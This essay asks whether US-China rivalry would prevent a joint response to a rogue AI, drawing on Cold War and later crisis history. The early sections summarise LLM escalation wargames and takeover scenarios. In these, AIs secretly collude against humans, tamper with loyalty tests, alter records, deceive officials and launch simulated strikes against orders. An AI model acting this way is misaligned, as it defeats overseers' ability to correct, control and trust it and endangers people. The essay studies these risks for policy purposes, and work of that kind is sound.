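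Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline and only a third of those with one. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended crises but willing to use nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Clymer's forged memo creates a similar deadline by putting the invasion three months away.

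These models were playing heads of state in a contest with a winner, which may have encouraged them to fight. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the advice models give. The researchers asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

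In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so an official who disliked the first answer could often get a different one by asking again.

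Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. A forger who could slip alarming reports into the material an AI adviser reads might therefore change its advice without tampering with the AI. But the models could only choose a level of escalation, from none to nuclear use. They could not recommend checking the evidence first, which is what a government would most need to do after a forged order.

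Jensen and colleagues also describe an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts another experiment, in which five models chose among 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

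The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move in a ten-round conflict where only their side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Washington and Beijing might conceivably get different advice from the same model if they asked in different languages, though a test in Japanese doesn't show that this would happen in Chinese.

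These results give good reason to keep such models away from decisions about war, but they are weaker evidence about an AI deliberately starting one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the closest finding, which comes from simulations by Xu and colleagues. In these, models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Even so, disobeying an order in a simulation is much easier than deceiving two intelligence services for months.

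### A peace treaty written by the AIs

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American AI, Agent-5, takes fewer risks than U3. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because humans could probably still switch it off, and gains power by giving useful advice instead. American officials give it more freedom because China is only months behind.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build new drones, missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons to counter them within months, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and few of the usual rules apply. As both countries follow their AIs' advice, the warnings about each other become more accurate.

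By this time the American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. Their goals differ, but neither wants a war with the other. In 2029 they propose that the two countries stop the build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want America and China to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. Consensus-1 instead inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and no rival AI is left to oppose it. It spreads its factories around the world, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

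The two governments negotiate, make concessions and let inspectors in, which is much of what people who worry about rivalry would want. The inspectors can confirm that both countries have installed Consensus-1, but not how it will behave. Cooperation fails to protect anyone because the governments have not recognised the AIs as a threat and have let them design the agreement. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would help only if people could check its most important terms without relying on the AIs that proposed them.

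In the story's other ending, the AIs' settlement benefits one country's leaders at the expense of the other's. The American AI, Safer-4, is loyal and suspects that its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is not. American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if China hands over the model's weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. China agrees to run a set of tests itself, and they find nothing wrong, possibly because DeepCent-2 has tampered with them.

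DeepCent-2 then offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while Beijing hears only about a peace treaty. Around 2030, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government. A Chinese official who took this story seriously would have good reason to reject any treaty the two countries' AIs had negotiated, even one that might prevent a catastrophe.

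An AI would not need unlimited powers of persuasion to do any of this. *AI 2027* leaves open whether even a superintelligence could have such powers, and says its plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. It mentions the AI Box experiment, in which one person plays a captive AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Some players have succeeded and others have failed. But a person playing a game has much less to lose than a general handing over weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how officials would behave.

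### Provocation followed by a settlement

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines both kinds of plot. Its version of Agent-4, the American AI that precedes Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, escapes, finds governments willing to host it, and allies with China's leading AI, Deep-2. The two AIs spread anti-American stories and encourage conflict. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response.

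The two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They fail because Washington limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure. Washington's loyal AI, Elara-3, advises making a deal, because the hostile AIs are influencing events and do not fear retaliation as humans do.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 then negotiate with Elara-3. The public learns of an arms control treaty, under which countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power until new chips are ready. A secret agreement gives Deep-2 half of the universe beyond Earth and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Another jointly designed Consensus-1 enforces both agreements. Humanity survives but loses three quarters of the resources it might have had in space,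 and the Chinese government falls.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, says the upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thinks the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have broken out, although he often sees similar events in the team's simulations. The scenario's author says he followed the version in which the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model.

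He also says he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the similar endings add little support to each other.

### Would rival AIs trust each other?

To settle secretly, two AIs would need some assurance that neither will cheat. In a response to *AI 2027*, a blogger called Gatlen doubts that they could get it. If one AI is much more capable, the weaker one cannot easily check whether a successor they build together will serve them both. Combining their goals might also take longer than they have, since an AI's values may be spread throughout its structure and hard to extract. Meanwhile, humans might notice the work, or another company might build a stronger AI first.

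Gatlen suggests a simpler bargain. Suppose a fight would give the American AI a 40 per cent chance of winning and the Chinese AI a 10 per cent chance, and would otherwise destroy both. They could instead hold a lottery that the American AI wins 80 per cent of the time, with the loser deleted. Each would double its chance of survival. But the loser would have a strong reason to hide a copy of itself, and no stronger party exists to enforce the result. A government would face the same commitment problem in a side deal with an AI.

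The scenarios suggest some ways around this problem. In the 2026 story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate at first because neither can win alone. Gradually replacing the old AIs with a new one could also discourage cheating. In *AI 2027*'s example, a country that breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30 per cent complete would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure already running the new AI, as well as everything its rival has. This helps only if both AIs trust the successor, and Gatlen doubts they would. Even in the 2026 story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are not entirely sure they have built their secret agreement into Consensus-1.

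Experiments suggest that cooperation may depend on which AIs are involved. In a 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them when their opponents were hostile, while Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. None of these models had human superiors to deceive, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether AIs would conspire. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are no better a guide to how an American AI would treat a Chinese one, because they all came from one company.

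Humans might be able to use distrust between AIs to uncover a plot. In one ending of *AI 2027*, researchers isolate several copies of Agent-4 and ask them the same detailed questions. The copies contradict each other, which finally gives the company enough evidence to shut the model down.

The 2026 scenario is less encouraging. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, and Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. In Beijing, experts who rely on China's own AI to interpret the published results lean towards thinking that Washington abandoned Agent-4 because it would not support American dominance. DeepCent, the Chinese company that holds a stolen copy of Agent-4, freezes the copy as a precaution but keeps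 the weights.

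## What did Cold War rivals do when they faced a common danger?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly had to decide whether to work together against something that threatened them both, while each could have destroyed the other with nuclear weapons. They were usually willing to exchange warnings, less willing to share technology, and very reluctant to act together against a third country.

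### Warnings and accidents

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Their leaders could not communicate quickly. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter proposing a settlement. The letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. A second letter with tougher terms arrived the next day, before Kennedy had answered the first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded cables to a telegraph company's bicycle messenger. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he saved time by having his answer read out on Moscow radio.

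Messages also failed to reach the armed forces. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but Soviet submarine officers later said they had never received it.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text to translate and study. They first made important use of it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention.

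In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, each country also promised to warn the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. If one of its own weapons was involved, it would try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. Much of this would suit an agreement about rogue AI if "AI system" replaced "nuclear weapon". But a nuclear weapon has an owner who knows roughly where it is, and the agreement relied on that owner to recognise the accident and report it.

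The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding or pointing guns at each other. The two navies promised to keep a safe distance, stop simulating attacks and use agreed signals. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, and serious incidents became less common. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, whose movements were among both navies' most closely guarded secrets.

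These agreements didn't require either government to give up weapons, and neither could gain much by refusing them. A captain could see for himself whether the other ship was keeping its distance. The agreements also came only after the scare, so in 1962 the two governments had to rely on slow messages.

A duty to warn also covers only the dangers that negotiators thought to include. The 1971 agreement covered nuclear weapons but not power stations. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it publicly until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

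### Sharing nuclear locks

Safety technology is harder to share than a warning. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. American officials then had to decide whether to help the Soviet Union do the same.

The argument for sharing locks was that they would protect both countries, because Americans would die if a Soviet officer launched a missile without orders. But explaining a lock in detail could reveal how American warheads worked, or how someone might disable them. A country confident in its locks might also keep more weapons ready to fire.

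The Kennedy administration shared the idea of nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, but not the engineering. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is unclear how much American encouragement contributed.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) examines such cases and argues that the technology matters as well as the politics. Rivals can share a simple idea in a speech or a document, but sharing a complex system also requires practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together. Such contact is difficult for rivals because it takes trust and may expose other secrets.

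Later American decisions fit this argument. In the 1990s the United States declined to help China with the locks. After 2001 it paid for fences, detectors and training at Pakistani nuclear sites but did not provide the locks. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

Similar fears would affect help with AI. If Washington supplied finished monitoring software for Chinese data centres, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that it also collected intelligence, and an American laboratory would worry that it revealed how the laboratory's own models worked. The laboratory could instead publish a general method for detecting an AI that was copying itself, which Chinese engineers could test on their own systems. Sharing methods before anyone needs them would largely avoid both problems.

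### A disease that threatened everyone

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) wipe it out everywhere. Progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began a larger campaign under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money, equipment and many specialists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

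Smallpox posed little danger to the two rivals. Both had already stopped it from spreading at home, but travellers could bring it back, so both had to keep vaccinating people. Eradication would save them that expense. Cooperating didn't require them to trust each other with military secrets, and neither would have become stronger by leaving the work to its rival. Progress was fairly easy to check, because health workers searched villages for cases and the WHO sent international commissions to confirm the results.

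Smallpox is a better comparison with a rogue AI in one respect, because a few surviving cases in any country could have restarted the epidemic. But the virus could not bargain with a government, people who caught it had visible symptoms, and health workers could spend ten years eradicating it.

While Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate smallpox, Soviet military scientists were secretly developing the virus as a weapon. They continued after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. A government could likewise help destroy every known copy of a rogue AI while secretly keeping one to study.

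### Washington's approach to Moscow about China

The closest parallel to a joint response is an attempt by two rivals to act together against a third party. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs one such attempt from declassified American documents. In January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his advisers that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on.

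Kennedy had some reason to expect Soviet help. Although China and the Soviet Union were both communist states, they had been quarrelling for years, and Moscow had stopped assisting the Chinese nuclear programme. Averell Harriman, one of Kennedy's senior diplomats, suggested that once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed a test ban, they could force China to stop the programme by threatening to destroy its facilities. In April the American military chiefs advised that overt force was unrealistic, but they thought Soviet cooperation in an air attack might prevent escalation and make China give in quickly.

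In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed to Dobrynin a private exchange of views on the subject. The ambassador instead complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drew up a series of joint measures that began with political persuasion and ended with American and Soviet air strikes. He believed Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the NATO plan. Kennedy was willing to consider this, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that America's allies were too deeply involved.

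Kennedy tried again in July, when Harriman was in Moscow to finish negotiating the test ban. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union, and said the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. As Burr and Richelson point out, Khrushchev also risked losing his standing among other communist countries if word of such talks leaked.

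By September 1964 a Chinese nuclear test seemed close. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack but still wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning, or even joint military action. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on 25 September. Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it would not matter against either superpower. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

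Distrust of Washington only partly explains these refusals. Soviet leaders said they saw much less danger than Kennedy did, and many American officials came to agree. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. He thought an attack might delay China's programme by four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt it underground. Some of the department's Soviet experts also saw an advantage in leaving China alone, since a few Chinese bombs could help deter Moscow without threatening the United States.

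American intelligence was also poor. Analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium and wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as the reactor producing it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American arms control officials had judged too small to produce weapons-grade material. As late as August 1964, the CIA expected no test before the end of the year. A joint strike based on this information might have hit the wrong targets or come too late.

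The failure to cooperate probably did no harm. Burr and Richelson point out that getting the bomb did not lead Mao to launch an onslaught on China's neighbours, and they think a strike would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. A country that refuses to join another against a common danger may have judged the danger correctly, so it is hard to use this case as proof that rivalry prevents *necessary* cooperation. But a government facing a rogue AI would not have hindsight, and Khrushchev's reasons for refusing would have appealed to him just as much if he had been wrong about the danger.

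### Moscow's approach to Washington about China

Six years later the positions were reversed. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) puts the number of Soviet dead at about 50. Fighting continued through the summer, and on 18 August the State Department recorded that Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities.

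Davydov was asking for less than Kennedy had wanted in 1963, because the Soviet Union could carry out the attack alone and needed only to know that Washington would stay out. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, wrote that a limited war between the two communist powers would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons.

But President Nixon had already begun to seek better relations with Beijing. Earlier in August he had asked Pakistan's leader to pass on a friendly message. Allen Whiting, an American expert on China, then warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the Soviet Union might attack China. He argued that Beijing's fear of an attack gave Washington an opportunity, because Beijing needed a counterweight to Moscow. The United States would lose that opportunity if it appeared to approve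 of an attack.

Officials therefore tried to avoid any sign of collusion. The State Department called Davydov's question a "curiosity" and judged an attack less likely than not. Kissinger disagreed, writing that the Soviets would not ask such things lightly. He warned Nixon that Moscow might be trying to make it look as if it was secretly consulting Washington, and asked for guidance telling American diplomats to deplore the reports of a planned strike.

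The Soviet questions did affect China. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China. According to CNA, Beijing had dismissed earlier nuclear threats but took those made that summer much more seriously. By October it had agreed to border talks and dropped a precondition for them. That may have been all Moscow intended. Burr thinks Davydov's question could have been intimidation, a real inquiry, or both.

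At the same time, Washington withdrew a destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait and told Beijing about it through Pakistan. China released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters, and Kissinger learned in December that the release was a direct reply. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

The Soviet Union tried again during arms control talks in 1970, when its negotiators suggested that the two superpowers agree to act together if another nuclear power planned or carried out a provocative attack. Nixon's administration saw that the proposal was aimed at China, which it hoped to use against the Soviet Union, and refused. In the same talks, the two governments did agree to warn each other about accidents, and that commitment became the 1971 agreement.

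A rogue AI threatened by one government could do what China did in 1969 and offer to be useful to the other government. But China wanted protection from an invasion, and the United States could help without letting it into American computer systems. Washington could also stop helping at any time, while an AI's host might soon lose that choice, as the discussion of side deals suggested.

### A Soviet warning about South Africa

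The third case went much better. In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter that the Soviet Union had found a nuclear test site in South Africa, in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite had passed over the site in early July. Brezhnev's message asked for "energetic efforts" by the United States and other governments to keep South Africa from becoming a nuclear power, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). The Soviets may have risked exposing a spy in South Africa by revealing what they knew.

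Washington could check Brezhnev's claim itself. In a draft reply attached to *Letter, Warren Christopher to William Hyland* (Christopher, 1977), the acting secretary of state asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, which would help American satellites photograph it. A newspaper report from the time, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, said American photographs had confirmed the discovery within a few days.

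Washington then told its allies. In the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), the secretary of state told the French foreign minister that American intelligence supported the Soviet claim, and that the United States and France had a particular duty to act because they were South Africa's two most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials. Brezhnev had also written to the British prime minister. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans seem to have had similar satellite pictures already but had not told Britain about the site, so the British heard about it first from the Soviet Union.

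Washington pressed South Africa to promise not to develop or test nuclear explosives. It also asked the government to put all its nuclear plants under international inspection and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Later in August, a message from the State Department (1977) described South Africa's response on the promise as encouraging. Carter discussed the site at a press conference on 23 August, and the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported to its government that he had called for international safeguards. South Africa denied everything, but no test took place at the site.

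The success was only partial. In 1977, American analysts correctly expected that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent one, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*. South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s and had started on a seventh when it ended the programme. Checking its promises was also much harder than finding the test site. Eight months after the discovery, American analysts were still far from certain what the South Africans were doing, according to the intelligence memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*.

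### Why the third attempt succeeded

The most important difference was probably that neither superpower wanted South Africa to have the bomb. South Africa was no use to Moscow as a partner, and its white minority rule embarrassed Washington. A South African test might also have led other African states to seek nuclear weapons or Soviet protection. China, by contrast, was a fellow communist state that Khrushchev could not openly betray in 1963, and by 1969 Nixon saw it as a possible counterweight to the Soviet Union.

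In the shutdown game described earlier, a government that can gain enough by holding out will do so even if it is sure the other will cooperate. Washington was close to that position in 1969. Better communication with Moscow would not have changed its answer, because American officials understood the question well enough and saw a better option. In 1977, there was little to gain by holding out.

Brezhnev also asked for less than Kennedy had. He wanted diplomatic pressure, which each government could apply in its own way, while Kennedy was considering Soviet-approved bombing raids on a large country. But the size of the request cannot explain everything, because Davydov wanted only American neutrality and Washington still moved closer to the intended target. The gain from standing aside therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the request.

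Evidence and timing helped too. American satellites could confirm Brezhnev's claim within days, whereas in 1963 and 1964 American analysts misunderstood the Chinese programme and disagreed about its importance. South Africa had not yet tested a bomb, so a promise not to test one could still achieve something, but by 1969 China had tested several.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, gave both governments a public reason to object, whether or not they were on friendly terms. In 1964, Robert Johnson had written that other countries might accept action against China if it was openly violating a worldwide agreement, but he saw that the agreement would come too late to affect China. A treaty on rogue AI would also come too late if governments waited for an AI to escape before negotiating it.

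Moscow also had selfish reasons for its warning. It could embarrass Western countries that had supplied South Africa, and it gave up nothing by asking them to act. Washington had more influence over South Africa and did most of the work. This suggests that a joint response can be useful even if the burden is unequal, as long as the country that has to act agrees about the danger. Such a response would be much harder to arrange if the rogue AI were running in China and Washington wanted Beijing to bear most of the burden.

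### An alliance whose members fought each other

In the Chinese civil war, both rivals were in much greater danger. The ruling Nationalists, under Chiang Kai-shek, had been fighting Mao Zedong's Communists since 1927. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, but Chiang wanted to defeat the Communists first. In December 1936 one of his generals kidnapped him to make him change his mind. Chiang stopped attacking the Communists, and after Japan began a full-scale invasion in July 1937 the two sides formed an alliance. Communist troops officially joined the national army but kept their own commanders.

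The alliance soon weakened. Each side expected to fight the other again after the war and tried to save its strength. The Communists expanded their territory behind Japanese lines, and the Nationalists blockaded the main Communist base with troops that could have fought Japan. In January 1941 Nationalist forces surrounded about 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army in Anhui province and killed or captured most of them. The Nationalists said the army had disobeyed an order to move north, while the Communists called the attack a betrayal.

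Even then, neither side formally ended the alliance, and both were still fighting Japan when it surrendered in 1945. Japanese officials approached Chiang's government several times, but neither Chiang nor Mao made peace with Japan. Wang Jingwei, one of the most senior Nationalists, did accept Japanese terms and led a government in occupied Nanjing from 1940. Japan therefore reached a side deal with a faction, but not with either of the main partners. Full-scale civil war resumed in 1946.

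This case counts against the simplest argument that rivalry prevents cooperation, because the two sides hated each other and still joined forces. But they did so only after Japan had spent years taking Chinese territory, and they survived their quarrels because China was too large for Japan to conquer quickly. A rogue AI might defeat its opponents in less time than the eight years these two sides spent cooperating poorly.

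### The cases compared

| Case | Was the danger equal for both? | Could one side gain by standing aside? | How much time was there? | Could compliance be checked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and accident agreements | Roughly | Hardly | Years | Partly | Lasting agreements |
| Nuclear locks | Roughly | Yes, by protecting secrets | Years | Hardly | Shared the idea, not the engineering |
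| Smallpox | Small for both | Hardly | More than ten years | Yes, except in secret laboratories | Eradication |
| China's bomb, 1963–64 | Washington thought it was; Moscow did not | Yes, Moscow | More than a year | Partly, by satellite | Refusal |
| Strike on China, 1969 | No, greater for Moscow | Yes, Washington | Weeks or months | Yes, a strike would have been obvious | Washington moved towards Beijing |
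| South Africa, 1977 | Roughly | Hardly | Weeks | The site could, the wider programme could not | No test, but six bombs later |
| Nationalists and Communists, 1937–45 | Both faced conquest | Yes, by saving troops | Eight years | Hardly | An alliance with fighting inside it |
| Rogue AI | Perhaps, but they might disagree | Probably | Perhaps days | Only in part | Unknown |

A rogue AI that could defeat every government would endanger both countries equally, whereas the danger in each of the nuclear cases was less evenly shared. But leaders act on the danger they perceive. If the AI came from an American laboratory and had damaged only American systems, Beijing might see it as mainly Washington's worry, as Khrushchev saw the Chinese bomb. Damage in both countries would make the case more like the Japanese invasion.

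On the second question, a rogue AI looks more like China in 1969 than South Africa in 1977. A government could gain by keeping its data centres running while its rival's were off, and an AI could offer it more. The gain might be brief, and the government might recognise this. Mao and Chiang also had a reason to hold back, because they could expect to survive a partial failure against Japan and go on fighting each other. The US and Chinese governments would not have that reason if both believed a rogue AI would leave neither in power.

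The comparison is least encouraging on speed. The quickest success in the table took several weeks and depended on satellites and a treaty already in place. The 1963 hotline took about ten months to set up after the crisis that made it seem necessary.

Some kinds of compliance would be easier to check than others. Each government could probably detect the shutdown of a giant data centre, just as Washington could photograph the Kalahari site. Finding out whether the other had kept a copy of the model would be harder, like checking for a secret smallpox laboratory. The two countries could therefore begin with large, visible steps, but these would not be enough if a small hidden copy remained dangerous.

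Seven cases, chosen because they are well documented and relevant, cannot give a reliable success rate. The sample also has a more serious bias, because it includes only dangers that humanity survived. Suppose rivals had faced 100 extreme dangers and cooperated in half of them, always successfully, while 20 of the 50 failures to cooperate had ended in human extinction. Historians could exist in only the remaining 80 cases. They would find cooperation in 50 of those, or 62.5 per cent, instead of the true 50 per cent, and would never find a failure that had caused extinction.

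Nuclear war was the only Cold War danger in the table likely to cause extinction, so the success rate may be only slightly distorted. The severity of failure is more distorted. Washington and Moscow could disagree about China in 1963 and 1969 because both could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Their disagreements show how rivals behave when failure is tolerable, but not whether they would have behaved differently had it been intolerable.

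## How have the United States and China behaved in emergencies they shared?

The United States and China have shared emergencies since the 1990s, including military accidents, a financial crash and a pandemic. China has often not answered American calls after military incidents. The two governments cooperated well against outside dangers at least twice, but later cooperated badly when COVID-19 appeared.

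### The 2001 aircraft collision

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3, with a crew of 24, made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island 26 minutes after the collision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

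Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing, told The Wire China (2026) that he tried to reach the Chinese Foreign Ministry as soon as he heard about the collision, but it wasn't taking calls. The ministry called him at about nine that evening, some 12 hours after the collision. President Bush waited longer, making around 12 attempts over several days to reach President Jiang Zemin, according to The Wire China's account of Bush's memoir.

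American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001) said the delay was partly because most of the Chinese government closed on Sundays. Prueher thinks Chinese officials wanted to agree on a plan before they talked to anyone, which fits the fact that the ministry had a negotiator and a list of accusations and demands ready when he arrived. Wang Xue, a Chinese scholar quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, argues that China deliberately refuses or delays calls to show resolve and pressure the other side. All three explanations may be partly true.

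The American military published its version of the 2001 collision while Washington was still waiting for the two governments to speak for the first time. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, Tang (2009), who was China's foreign minister during the incident, complains that this account came out six hours after the collision and did not mention the missing pilot.

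They then spent two days arguing about whose fault it was. Kenneth Lieberthal, an American expert on China, advised Prueher that Beijing would never accept the blame, and Prueher got permission from Washington to drop the subject. Prueher also passed messages to Jiang through two men close to the Chinese leader, whom he had got to know before the crisis. China released the crew after 11 days in return for a letter saying that the United States was sorry about the pilot's death and the landing without permission. Tang treated the letter as a formal apology, while the Americans said they had admitted no fault.

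The two governments therefore solved the problem without agreeing on its cause, and could in principle shut down a rogue AI the same way. But nothing was getting worse while they argued about the EP-3, and both had reasons to settle. Prueher points out that China was hoping to join the World Trade Organization and host the Olympics. He thinks a similar crisis would be harder to resolve now, partly because he doubts that Xi Jinping has that kind of personal relationship with anyone.

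### The calls of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China held large military exercises around the island. Republic World's *China's army officials 'ghosting' calls from Pentagon amid tensions over Taiwan* (2022), citing Politico, reports that senior Chinese officers did not return several calls that week from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the top US general, Mark Milley.

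On 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings about safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on illegal migration, legal assistance, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). A defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. The telephone lines between the two countries' defence ministers and between their chiefs of staff still existed, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*.

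Beijing was willing to withhold cooperation on climate change, which threatens China too, to punish Washington over something else. This is good evidence for the argument about rivalry, but a few months without climate talks did China very little harm. Withholding cooperation would harm China much more if an AI were spreading through its networks.

Xi and President Biden met in November 2022 and agreed to reopen several of the channels. Then, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023) reports that Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the shootdown, and that Beijing refused. Five days later,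 China's defence ministry said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks (The Washington Times, 2023). Washington had also cut a channel by calling off its secretary of state's visit to Beijing.

| Incident | Who called | Answer | Why it took so long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | The American ambassador, then the president | About 12 hours for the ambassador, days for the president | A Sunday, no agreed position, perhaps deliberate pressure |
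| Ship surrounded in the South China Sea, 2009 | American officials | About 24 hours | Unclear |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Austin and Milley | None that week | A warning to Washington |
| Balloon, 2023 | Austin | Refused | Anger at the shootdown |

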